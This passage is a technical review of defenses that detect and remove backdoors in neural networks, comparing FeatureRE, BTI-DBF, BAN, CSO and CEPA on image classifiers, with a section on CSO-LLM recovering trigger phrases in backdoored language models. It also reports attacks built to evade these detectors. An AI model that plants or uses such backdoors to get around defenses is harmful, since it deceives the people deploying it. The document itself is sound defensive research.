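When Seddik and Seddik let training choose u, the learned direction combined the trigger direction with the difference between the two classes. For a trigger of size 4, u had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger. For a trigger of size 16, that fell to 64%, which implies an overlap of about 77% with the class difference, so u leaned slightly more towards the class difference than towards the trigger. Even so, the larger trigger moved the neuron's feature by about 10, while the two class averages were about 2.3 apart, and ASR stayed within three percentage points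 of the best possible.

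## How else can backdoor features be separated from benign ones?

FeatureRE looks for backdoor features directly, although the defender has no triggered pictures to learn them from. Because the defender does have clean pictures, several later methods work out which features the network uses for those and look for the backdoor in what remains.

### BTI-DBF starts from the benign features

BTI-DBF splits the network at the last convolutional layer and learns a single mask m, with 1 for benign features and 0 for backdoor ones. Xu and colleagues choose the mask that minimises

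loss(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − loss(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y)

over clean pictures x with their true labels y. The first loss is small when the selected features are enough to classify the pictures. The minus sign rewards a mask whose leftover features classify them badly.

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a trigger generator G to minimise

‖m ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖,

while keeping G(x) within a distance of 0.3 from x. G therefore tries to move the leftover features as far as possible without disturbing the benign ones. Take the toy network with a mask of (1, 1, 0). A generator that raises s by 4 and leaves c1 and c2 alone scores −4. If it also raised c2 by 1, the score would worsen to −3.

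Neither formula contains a target label, so BTI-DBF doesn't need FeatureRE's search over labels. It trains one mask and one generator, runs the generated pictures through the network, and takes the most common predicted label as the target. On CIFAR-10 this took 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time, and the advantage grows with the number of classes.

Not needing a target label also helps when an attack has several. To repair a network, Xu and colleagues retrain it on G's pictures with their true labels, and update G as the network changes. On five all-to-all attacks, this cut the attack success rate from 65–92% to below 3%.

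The drawback is that the generator's objective doesn't require any picture to be misclassified. Some label will always be the most common, so BTI-DBF reports a target even for a clean network.

To test whether the mask matters, Xu and colleagues set all its entries to zero, so that G moved all the features as far as it could. The share of trials in which the method found the right target label fell from 100% to 68% for BadNets, 58% for the clean-label attack, 42% for Blend, 24% for WaNet and 22% for IAD, and from 98% to 44% for BppAttack. Random guessing would give 10%, so without the mask the method was not far above chance on WaNet and IAD.

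The choice of layer matters for the same attacks. BTI-DBF found the IAD target in 100% of trials at the last convolutional layer but in only 16% at the 15th. It found the WaNet target in only 20% of trials at the 11th layer, but found the BadNets target in at least 94% at every layer tested. This agrees with the vision transformer experiments, where triggers that vary with the picture produced a shared response only in later layers.

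### How the mask can collapse

The BAN paper, from a different group also led by a Xu, points out that BTI-DBF's mask objective has a trivial solution, a mask of all ones.

A mask that selects every feature does well on both terms of the objective without separating backdoor features from benign ones. The network classifies clean pictures as well as it does without the mask. The leftover features are all zero, so the head, apart from its biases, gives all ten classes the same score. Each class then gets a probability of 10%, and the cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, which counts as bad classification in the objective.

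To do better, a mask would have to leave features that push the head toward wrong classes, with a loss above 2.30. Backdoor features could do that if they were active, but the objective uses only clean pictures. In the toy network, s is zero on all of them, so its mask entry affects neither term of the objective and keeps its starting value. BTI-DBF's printed algorithm starts the mask at zero, which would label s a backdoor feature by default, whereas starting at one would label it benign.

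The BAN paper's remedy is a penalty on the mask's size:

loss(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − loss(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y) + λ|m|.

Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF with and without the penalty on 20 ResNet-18 models per attack. Without the penalty, BTI-DBF flagged 5 of the BadNets models, none of the Blend models, 7 of the WaNet models, 19 of the IAD models and all 20 BppAttack models. With the penalty, it flagged at least 18 models for every attack. Neither version flagged any of the 20 clean models.

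The mask is sensitive to the penalty weight λ. In one CIFAR-10 example from Xu and colleagues, the mask's total, which can be at most 8,192, was 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. (The code presumably scales the total down, since 0.7 × 7,898 would be far larger than both losses.) At 0.8, the leftover features classified clean pictures with a loss of 0.23, much better than the 0.99 of the supposedly benign ones. Nearly all features stay on the benign side if the penalty is too small, but making it even slightly too large puts most of the useful benign features on the backdoor side.

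### Which attacks have prominent features?

Xu and colleagues used the same masks, with λ = 0.75, to measure how strongly each attack's features stand out. The table gives the mask's total as a share of its maximum, and the loss when the head receives only the leftover features of clean pictures.

| Attack | Mask total, no penalty | Mask total, with penalty | Leftover loss, no penalty | Leftover loss, with penalty |
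|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98% | 28% | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 99% | 25% | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 94% | 90% | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 96% | 96% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 89% | 87% | 2.78 | 2.80 |

They conclude that BadNets and Blend produce weak backdoor features, while WaNet, IAD and BppAttack produce strong ones. This would explain why some feature-based detectors do worse than Neural Cleanse on the simplest attacks.

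I think the numbers support this less firmly than they seem to. Only BppAttack's leftover loss is well above 2.30, the value for a head that receives nothing. IAD's mask is 96% full, and its leftover loss of 2.25 is about what an almost empty set of leftovers would produce. λ = 0.75 also lies in the narrow range where the example mask collapsed from nearly full to nearly empty, so the contrast between networks may partly reflect which side of that drop each one fell on.

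Varying the amount of poisoning gives better evidence that the leftovers can contain a backdoor. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures with BadNets, the leftover loss was 0.17. It rose to 2.06 at 10% poisoning, 2.43 at 20% and 4.27 at 50%. A loss of 4.27 means the head typically gives the true class a probability of only about 1.4%, so these features do mislead it. ASR was above 98% at every poisoning rate, so a backdoor can work almost perfectly while its features hardly stand out.

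Prominence therefore depends on training as well as trigger type. The comparison between attacks used 5% poisoning for BadNets and Blend but each other attack's default settings, so some of the gap may come from those settings.

### BAN adds noise to the weights

BAN does not rely on the mask alone. It also disturbs the network's weights to provoke the backdoor. For a neuron with weights w, constant b and input h, the disturbed output is

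φ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b).

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ. BAN chooses them by gradient steps that maximize the network's errors on clean pictures, keeping both values within a limit of 0.3 for CIFAR-10. In a clean network, these errors are spread over many classes. In a backdoored one, strengthening the neurons that lead to the target label easily causes errors, so many of the errors go to that label even though no picture contains the trigger.

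The outcome varied a lot between random starts, so Xu and colleagues added the mask to make the effect stronger. They pass only the leftover features of the disturbed network to the head,

B((1 − m) ⊙ A_noisy(x)),

and flag the model if the predictions concentrate on one label. In a small four-layer network with a BadNets backdoor, 3,607 of 5,000 clean pictures went to the target label. In its clean counterpart, 419 did.

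This makes BAN less dependent on a good separation. The leftover BadNets features in the table still classify clean pictures well, yet BAN flagged all 20 of the ResNet-18 models with that attack. It also flagged 18 of the 20 Blend models and none of the 20 clean ones. It took 56 seconds per model and used 500 clean pictures, but it does not reconstruct a trigger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask may not line up with the benign and backdoor features, which is the problem the rotated toy network illustrated.

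### CSO removes a class's own features

Most detectors compute a number for each label and look for an outlier. A class with distinctive features can have an extreme value without any backdoor, which can cause a false alarm or hide the real target. Yang, Miller and Kesidis propose a method called CSO, which removes each class's own features from the search, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026).

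The derivation is for a linear classifier, which scores a class by w·z, where w is the class's weight vector and z is the feature vector. For example, the target class might have weights (3, 0, 2) and another class (0, 4, 0). Clean examples of the target lie along axis 1, and clean examples of the other class lie along axis 2. The target's weight of 2 on axis 3 comes from the trigger.

A simple detector finds the largest score each class can reach with a z of length 1. That maximum is the length of w:

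- target: √(3² + 0² + 2²) ≈ 3.6;
- other class: √(0² + 4² + 0²) = 4.

The clean class looks more suspicious than the target. CSO repeats the search but requires z to be orthogonal to the class's own clean examples. For the target, z can no longer use axis 1, so the maximum is 2, which comes entirely from the backdoor on axis 3. For the clean class, z can no longer use axis 2, and the maximum falls to 0.

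The argument assumes that a class's weights are a sum of its training examples, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. Removing those examples leaves nothing of a clean class's weights, but the target's sum includes triggered pictures from other classes, and part of them survives. Yang and colleagues cite support vector machines and the perceptron, two standard ways to train linear classifiers, as cases where the assumption holds. But the usual multi-class versions also subtract examples of other classes, so the clean score would be small rather than zero. If the other class's weights were (−1, 4, 0), its score after the removal would be 1, still below the target's 2.

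### From right angles to a cosine penalty

A deep network doesn't give each class a fixed direction to remove. CSO therefore learns a separate mask v_t for each class t, using BTI-DBF's objective on clean pictures of that class alone, with 1 marking the class's own features. It then defines a penalty for a candidate input z:

C_t(z) = average over clean pictures x of class t of max(0, cos(A(z), v_t ⊙ A(x))).

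CSO adds a penalty, λC_t, to the loss of an existing detector and leaves the rest unchanged. The penalty is high when the candidate's features point in the same direction as the class's own features.

In the linear example with λ = 5, moving z towards axis 1 raises the target class's score by at most 3 but adds a penalty of 5, so the best z is (0, 0, 1), with a score of 2. For the other class, moving z towards axis 2 raises the score by 4 but adds a penalty of 5, so its best score is 0. Both results are the same as before.

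Without the maximum with zero, the formula would reward pointing away from the class's features. The target's best z would then be (−0.71, 0, 0.71), with a score of only −0.71. In tests on BadNets models where the backdoor applied to a single source class, leaving out the maximum lowered detection from 96% to 70%.

### What CSO adds to existing detectors

Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates at which each attack still worked, which makes detection difficult. They added CSO to detectors including Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD searches for an input that maximises the gap between one label's score and the next-highest score, and flags a label whose gap is unusually large. It needs no clean pictures on its own, but uses ten per class when combined with CSO.

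The table shows the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10 for all-to-one attacks, over five runs on each of ten models. A verdict on a backdoored model counts as correct only if it identifies the right target label.

| Model (share of data poisoned) | MMBD | MMBD with CSO | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% | 72% | 70% |
| BadNets (0.1%) | 82% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
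| WaNet (5%) | 90% | 88% | 26% | 54% |
| IAD (5%) | 76% | 84% | 44% | 74% |
| Clean-label (5%) | 30% | 76% | 0% | 4% |
| BppAttack (1%) | 0% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

CSO helped most where MMBD was weak, and it also reduced false alarms. Attacks on a single source class were harder to detect, and MMBD with CSO reached a detection rate of 96% for BadNets but only 20% for WaNet. The BadNets rate fell to 70% when the attack also trained the network to ignore the trigger in other classes. With 10% of the data poisoned, the detection rate for all-to-one attacks was at least 88% for WaNet, IAD, the clean-label attack and BppAttack.

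BTI-DBF has no way to declare a model clean, and in the same tests Yang and colleagues found that it flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. When they required all of the generated pictures to receive the same label, false alarms fell to 60%, but correct verdicts on the all-to-one BadNets models fell from 72% to 12%. The BAN paper reported no false alarms for BTI-DBF, presumably because it used a different decision rule.

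### Do triggers resemble the target class?

CSO works only if the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. To check this, Yang and colleagues used the target class's features at the last convolutional layer to measure the cosine similarity between various pictures and clean pictures of the target class.

| Attack | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Target class, no trigger |
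|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| IAD | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BppAttack | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Judging by these figures, whether a backdoor adds features of its own or moves pictures towards the target class seems to depend on the attack. The IAD and BppAttack triggers made pictures of other classes look much more like the target class to the network. The other three triggers changed the label without increasing this similarity. The experiments used different poisoning rates and two versions of ResNet-18, so the trigger may not be the only cause of this difference.

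The similarity does not predict CSO's success very well. IAD has a high similarity, but MMBD with CSO detected it in 84% of trials. A trigger can share most of its features with the target class and still have enough features of its own for CSO to find.

Yang and colleagues tested this with an attack designed to defeat CSO. The target was "dog", and the trigger was an 8 × 8 pixel piece of a dog's face, cropped at random from a larger one. Increasing the blending ratio from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the similarity from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 of real dog pictures. Detection was 100% up to a ratio of 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, by which point the dog's face was easy to see.

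This attacker could only choose the trigger. An attacker who also controls training can train the network to make triggered and clean features indistinguishable. Against one such method, MMBD detected no attacks, and MMBD with CSO detected 40%.

### A version for language models

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CSO to language models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In these models, a search for triggers tends to find words that naturally suggest the target answer. The paper adds a penalty that compares the change a candidate phrase makes to the features with the direction from clean examples of other answers to clean examples of the target answer. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th to second among about 30,000 candidates. With a larger model and seven answers,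 the search recovered 25 of 30 trigger words in one set of ten models and all 30 in another. The method detected none of the models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", two words that already suggest the target answer.

### Inverting the backdoor among the activations

Another group at Penn State, including two of CSO's authors, had earlier dispensed with masks altogether. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the backdoor as a shift that is nearly the same for every picture. Their method, CEPA, gives each clean picture x its own small change d_x and looks for a common shift μ in the features. For a candidate label t, it minimises the average over pictures of

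−log p_t(x + d_x) + λ‖A(x + d_x) − A(x) − μ‖²,

where p_t is the probability the network gives to label t. The first term pushes each picture towards the label, and the second pushes all of them to get there by the same shift. After each update of the d_x, the best μ is simply the average shift:

μ = average of (A(x + d_x) − A(x)).

This is the formula for the backdoor direction r, with the defender's altered pictures instead of triggered ones. CEPA is meant to estimate that direction without the trigger.

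For each label, CEPA computes σ/‖μ‖, where μ is the average shift and σ measures how far individual shifts lie from it. A backdoor should make this ratio unusually small and ‖μ‖ unusually large. In the toy network, the trigger that always sets s = 4 has a ratio of 0. The content-dependent trigger, s = 2 + (c1 − c2)/2, has an average shift of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so its ratio is 0.41.

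The ratio avoids two of FeatureRE's difficulties. Rotating the axes changes neither σ nor ‖μ‖, so the trigger doesn't have to align with individual units. Dividing all the features by ten also divides both σ and ‖μ‖ by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

CEPA also differs from FeatureRE in assuming that the trigger shifts a unit by a constant amount, rather than bringing it to a constant value. If a unit varies from 0 to 2 on clean pictures, a trigger that adds 4 fits CEPA's assumption, although the final value ranges from 4 to 6. A trigger that sets the unit to exactly 4 fits FeatureRE's assumption instead, since the final value is constant while the shift ranges from 2 to 4.

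Li and colleagues tested CEPA on one clean ResNet-18 and four backdoored ones, each with a different attack, using ten clean pictures per class. They scored outliers as Neural Cleanse does, with a score above 2 counted as suspicious. At the fifth layer, the true target's ‖μ‖ scored 27.5 for BadNets and between 7.1 and 7.5 for WaNet, Blend and a faint chessboard pattern. The clean model scored 0.5. At the 13th layer, CEPA failed to detect the chessboard attack, and the clean model's ratio scored 2.02. Li and colleagues suggest combining layers and flagging a model if any score reaches 2, but that rule would have flagged their clean model.

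CEPA worked best with an early layer, although BTI-DBF needed the last one for WaNet. Li and colleagues explain that near the output, the ordinary signal for the target class masks the trigger's signal. CEPA also tailors its change to each image, so it may find, in early layers, a shift shared across images that the attacker's warp does not produce there.

To return to pixels, CEPA takes a new picture and searches for a change d that minimises

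‖A(x + d) − (A(x) + μ)‖².

The resulting pictures received the target label in 81% of cases for WaNet and 89–93% for the other three attacks. Li and colleagues don't report the same test on a clean network, so these tailored changes may not depend on the backdoor.

They also trained a network to make the trigger's shift vary as much as possible between images. The attack needed 50% of the data poisoned to reach an ASR of 75%, and CEPA still detected it. But the attacker varied the shift at the second-to-last layer, while CEPA analyzed the fifth, so the test does not show what happens when both use the same layer.

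CEPA took about two hours on the CIFAR-10 network, which took 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on a network with 100 classes. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), a later Penn State conference paper, describes the same approach and reports that it compares favourably with other published defences.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | What it returns |
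|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | A few units take nearly fixed values on triggered pictures | About ten clean pictures per class; a search for each label or pair | Verdict, target label, feature mask and pattern, trigger generator |
| BTI-DBF | The backdoor uses features that clean pictures don't need | 2,500 clean pictures for CIFAR-10; one search | Suspected target label, feature mask, trigger generator |
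| BAN | Noise in the weights sends errors to the target label | 500 clean pictures for CIFAR-10; one search | Verdict and target label |
| CSO | The trigger has some features that the target class lacks | Usually ten clean pictures per class; an existing detector to modify | The existing detector's output, which may include a trigger |
| CEPA | The trigger shifts every picture's features by nearly the same amount | Ten clean pictures per class for CIFAR-10; a search for each label | Verdict, target label, common shift, a tailored change for each picture |

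## How well does FeatureRE detect and remove backdoors?

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly and cut the average attack success rate to 0.26%. In 2024, two groups with rival methods tested FeatureRE and got much worse detection results. One measured an average detection accuracy of 72.5%, and the other found that FeatureRE identified the right target label in about a fifth of trials on WaNet and IAD. The removal results vary even more, from almost complete success on some attacks to no effect on others.

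### The original detection tests

Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four attacks and tested them alongside 20 clean ones. They gave FeatureRE ten clean pictures per class. They also tested WaNet on a smaller scale on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each. The 93% is the average accuracy over these six tests, in which clean and backdoored models count equally.

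The table compares FeatureRE with three older methods by how many CIFAR-10 models each flagged in each group of 20. ABS scans for suspicious neurons, DeepInspect is another trigger-inversion method, and K-Arm is the pixel-trigger search whose scheduler FeatureRE borrows.

| Models | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| BadNets | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
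| Filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| IAD | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |

K-Arm did slightly better than FeatureRE on BadNets, finding every backdoored model without a false alarm. FeatureRE's lead came entirely from the other three attacks, whose triggers don't fit a small fixed patch. This is good evidence for searching among features, but weaker evidence for FeatureRE's particular geometry, because the comparison included no other feature-space method.

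FeatureRE also outperformed two detectors that are trained on clean and backdoored networks. On WaNet, one of them found 1 of 20 backdoored networks, while FeatureRE found 17. The other found 16 of 20 and flagged four clean networks. FeatureRE found 18 of those 20 backdoored networks and flagged no clean ones.

FeatureRE's detection accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% across five network architectures for BadNets, the filter attack, WaNet and IAD. Wang and colleagues also tested it with a larger network on full-size photographs, using five backdoored models for each of the same four attacks and five clean models. FeatureRE detected 18 of the 20 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones.

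### How much 20 models can show

If FeatureRE flags 18 of 20 WaNet models, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 70% to 97%. If it flags all 20, the interval still extends down to about 84%. These intervals apply only to future models made the same way as the 20 tested, with the same trigger, architecture and training code, so they don't cover networks trained by another lab.

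Wang and colleagues probably used the same 20 clean networks in all four CIFAR-10 tests, so the tests provide less evidence about false alarms than they appear to. FeatureRE flagged exactly one clean network in each test, and the other methods' counts also repeat across the tests. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

The sensitivity tests used 20 IAD models and 20 clean ones. With looser limits on image change, spread or mask size, FeatureRE detects more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. Raising the mask size limit from 3% to 10% of the features increased the number of backdoored models found from 17 to 19, and the number of false alarms from zero to two. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95% in every setting.

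That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the default values gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, for all three limits. The counts at the defaults also match the main IAD test exactly, so both tests probably used the same models. If Wang and colleagues chose the defaults by looking at these results, the 95% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, though probably not by much, since the settings differ by only one or two models.

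The amount of clean data mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten pictures per class and changed little between 10 and 100.

### Later tests by rival groups

In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE on models of three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many models FeatureRE flagged in each group of 20.

| Models | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
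| Clean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| BadNets | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Blend | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| WaNet | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| IAD | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| BppAttack | 12 | 5 | 16 |

The 72.5% average covers all 18 cells, so clean models account for only a sixth of it, whereas they account for half of the 2022 average. Weighting clean and backdoored models equally raises FeatureRE's accuracy to about 77%. For ResNet-18, equal weighting gives 80% for BadNets and 83% for both WaNet and IAD, compared with 98%, 93% and 95% in the original tests.

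With only 20 models per attack, chance could explain the drops from 18 to 15 on WaNet and from 19 to 15 on IAD. It is a less likely explanation for the drop from 20 to 14 on BadNets, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Chance is also unlikely to explain the overall drop across the three attacks, from 57 of 60 backdoored models found by FeatureRE in the original tests to 44 of 60 in the later ones.

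The failure on BadNets is surprising because BadNets is the simplest attack in the table and both groups used a 3 × 3 patch and poisoned 5% of the training data. On ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse detected all 20 BadNets models and all 20 Blend models with no false alarms. It detected none of the IAD or BppAttack models, while FeatureRE detected 15 IAD models and 12 BppAttack models.

The results also vary by architecture without an obvious pattern. FeatureRE detected more models backdoored with WaNet on DenseNet121 than on ResNet-18, but fewer backdoored with Blend. The ranking of attacks changes between architectures, which suggests that the search is sensitive to the scale and shape of each network's features. If the differences came only from how well each trigger fits the geometry, the attacks should rank roughly the same on every architecture.

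In the same tests, Neural Cleanse averaged 60.6%, UNICORN 78.6%, a corrected version of BTI-DBF 86.4%, and BAN itself 97.2%.

The BTI-DBF paper, by Xu and colleagues, reports the worst results for FeatureRE. In the CIFAR-10 trials described earlier, FeatureRE identified the right target 18% of the time for WaNet and 22% for IAD. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, the rates were 32% for WaNet and 24% for IAD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they were 34% for WaNet and 22% for IAD.

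Those figures are still poor, but they are far above the success rate of guessing, about 2% on the traffic signs and 1% on ImageNet. FeatureRE apparently picks up something real about these backdoors in a minority of trials. However, the 50 trials per attack came from only ten models, so a few easy models could account for most of the successes.

### Why the tests disagree

#### Different definitions of success

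A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored but identify the wrong target label. Wang and colleagues and the BAN group counted this as a correct detection, whereas the BTI-DBF group counted it as a failure. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap. FeatureRE flagged only one of 20 clean networks in 2022, so it rarely mistook an ordinary label for a backdoor target. It would have to make that mistake much more often in backdoored networks for the scoring difference alone to reduce a detection rate of 90% to a target-label rate of 18%.

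The BTI-DBF group also judged FeatureRE by the images it generates, which can fail even when the feature splices it bases its verdict on succeed. Their comparison included no clean models, so it doesn't measure whether FeatureRE can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

#### Settings and clean data

In the BAN tests, Xu and colleagues found that FeatureRE's default settings "could not work even for BadNets". They then loosened the limits beyond those in the published code, allowing an image change of 0.2, a spread of 1.2 and a mask of 6% of the features. FeatureRE still missed six of the 20 BadNets models on ResNet-18.

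They had the opposite problem with UNICORN. With its default settings, it found a working trigger in every network, including the clean ones, so they had to adjust its limits too. This is to be expected when a method puts fixed limits on activations, because their scale is arbitrary.

FeatureRE had 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures in the original tests, 500 in the BAN tests and 2,500 in the BTI-DBF tests, so a shortage of clean pictures can't explain the later results.

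#### Different networks

The same attack can produce noticeably different models. In the 2022 removal experiments, the IAD network had a BA of 91.6% and an ASR of 92.4%, compared with 93.2% and 97.9% in the BAN paper and 94.1% and 99.4% in the BTI-DBF paper. The later networks had learned both the clean task and the backdoor better.

Longer training could make FeatureRE's task harder, because it may pull triggered pictures closer to the clean average of the target class, and FeatureRE treats resemblance to that class as evidence against a backdoor. Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing it would require running FeatureRE on the same network at several stages of training.

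Detection also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested UNICORN and BTI-DBF on BadNets models with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. UNICORN was correct in 54% of trials and BTI-DBF in 72%, compared with the 95% and 100% their developers reported at 5% poisoning. They did not test FeatureRE, and all of its BadNets results above come from models with 5% poisoning or an unstated rate, so its performance on lightly poisoned models is still unknown.

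#### Who ran the test

Every comparison so far comes from researchers testing their own method against others, and their own method came first every time. BTI-DBF found the right target in 98–100% of CIFAR-10 trials in its own paper, but in the BAN paper its original version flagged only 51 of 100 backdoored ResNet-18 models.

This need not involve bad faith, since developers know which settings make their own method work and have little reason to spend weeks finding good ones for a competing method. The BAN group at least tried to fix FeatureRE's settings and explained what they changed. The BTI-DBF group kept the defaults, which is easier to reproduce but risks testing a method that isn't working properly.

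Other defences have this problem too. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. They found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, architecture and other test conditions. Stefanos Koffas, who co-wrote the review, had also worked on BAN, but the review's conclusion doesn't depend on BAN being better than its competitors.

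### Evidence from 2026

The TrojAI competition is the closest to a neutral test, since its evaluators withheld their test data from the competing teams, but its sponsor, the US intelligence research agency IARPA, also funded FeatureRE. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but less effective on large networks.

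That verdict covers the whole family of trigger-inversion methods across several kinds of model, so it supports the general strategy more than FeatureRE's version of it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They planted backdoors directly in the weights, and Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN together did little better than guessing at distinguishing the backdoored models from clean ones.

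There still seems to be no neutral test of FeatureRE on ordinary attacks, run by people without a rival defence or a new attack to promote. Such a test would need to run every method on the same networks, tune each method's thresholds on a separate set of clean and backdoored models, and report both whether the method judges a network to be backdoored and which target label it identifies.

### False alarms and natural triggers

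In the BAN tests, FeatureRE flagged 10 of 60 clean networks (about 17%) as backdoored. The looser limits probably caused some of these errors. Xu and colleagues do not mention filtering out natural triggers, so the lack of a filter may also have contributed.

When backdoors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged networks are clean. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 downloaded networks are backdoored. With the 94% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the original CIFAR-10 tests, FeatureRE would correctly flag 94 networks and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be right. With the 76% and 10% rates from the BAN tests on ResNet-18, about one in 14 would be right. Accuracy measured on a test set where half the models are backdoored does not reflect this problem.

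UNICORN, which has a more flexible search, seems to do worse. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it wrongly flagged clean networks in 48% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 54% on the traffic signs, perhaps because of the distinctive class features that CSO is meant to suppress.

Reese and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the TrojAI programme, where clean models often contained "natural Trojans". For instance, a network might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit this without tampering with the network.

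More classes give a search more opportunities to find such a weakness. FeatureRE flags a model if any label passes its test. If a ten-class network has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and every label is equally and independently likely to cause one, then a 200-class network has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The true false-alarm rate is probably lower than 64%, because labels aren't independent and the search doesn't test them all equally thoroughly. Wang and colleagues tested five clean networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and FeatureRE flagged none of them. If the rate were 64%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But five networks are too few to show that the rate is low.

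### The cost of scanning many classes

Wang and colleagues reported that FeatureRE took an average of 531 seconds with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 8,935 seconds, or about two and a half hours, on the 200-class ImageNet subset. The BAN group measured 298 seconds for FeatureRE with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but 6,054 seconds with DenseNet121. BAN took 56 seconds with ResNet-18 and 134 seconds with DenseNet121.

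The estimates for ImageNet differ much more. The BAN group found that FeatureRE, with default settings, needed more than two hours for a single class. At that rate, all 200 classes would take more than 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, so the group left FeatureRE out of its tests on larger datasets.

Hardware is unlikely to explain a more than 150-fold difference. The scheduler is a more likely explanation, because it skips the full search for most labels. If a full search of one class takes about two hours, the two and a half hours reported in 2022 allow little more than one full search and a brief check of the other 199 labels.

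At that scale, detection depends largely on whether the scheduler picks the right label early. There is little direct evidence that it does. In the original 200-class test, which used ISSBA, FeatureRE detected four of five backdoored models. BTI-DBF and BAN avoid the problem because they don't search label by label.

### Removing the backdoor

FeatureRE removes a backdoor by flipping the sign of the units in its mask. Wang and colleagues tested this on the filter attack, WaNet and IAD on CIFAR-10, and on WaNet for the digits and traffic signs. Across the five tests, average ASR fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, and BA never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. With the same ten pictures per class, Neural Attention Distillation left an average ASR of 40.14%, and I-BAU, another method that retrains the network, left 7.29%.

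Those results don't include BadNets. The paper's appendix refers to a BadNets figure in the main removal table, but the table has no BadNets row. The next table shows why this omission matters. It gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10 in the two later sets of tests. Plain fine-tuning means briefly retraining the network on clean pictures, without looking for a trigger or a subspace.

| Attack | No defence, BAN tests | Plain fine-tuning, BAN tests | FeatureRE, BAN tests | FeatureRE, BTI-DBF tests |
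|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 35.42% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 40.50% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| IAD | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0% | 0.39% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 4.46% | 98.13% | 100% |

The two groups agree closely except on BadNets. FeatureRE almost eliminated WaNet and IAD, weakened Blend, and had no effect on BppAttack. Averaged over the five attacks in the BAN tests, it left an attack success rate of 47.45%, compared with 38.76% for plain fine-tuning and 2.21% for BAN's repair method.

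#### Where removal failed

The BadNets removal result in the BAN tests is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues used FeatureRE's default settings, which had failed to detect BadNets. The search may have found no useful mask, in which case flipping the units it selected would leave the backdoor in place. FeatureRE barely lowered BA, from 93.37% to 93.15%, which would normally count in its favor, but flipping irrelevant units would have the same effect.

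One could test whether the search or the assumed geometry is wrong by using the real trigger to choose which units to flip. If the ASR then fell, the backdoor would fit a small mask, and the search would be at fault. If it didn't, the cause would be either the assumed geometry or flipping itself, which can't disable a trigger that works by setting units to zero.

FeatureRE failed more clearly against BppAttack, because it failed in both groups' tests and plain fine-tuning was enough to cut the ASR to 4.46%. In the BTI-DBF tests, FeatureRE also left BppAttack with an ASR of 63% on the traffic signs and 99.65% on ImageNet.

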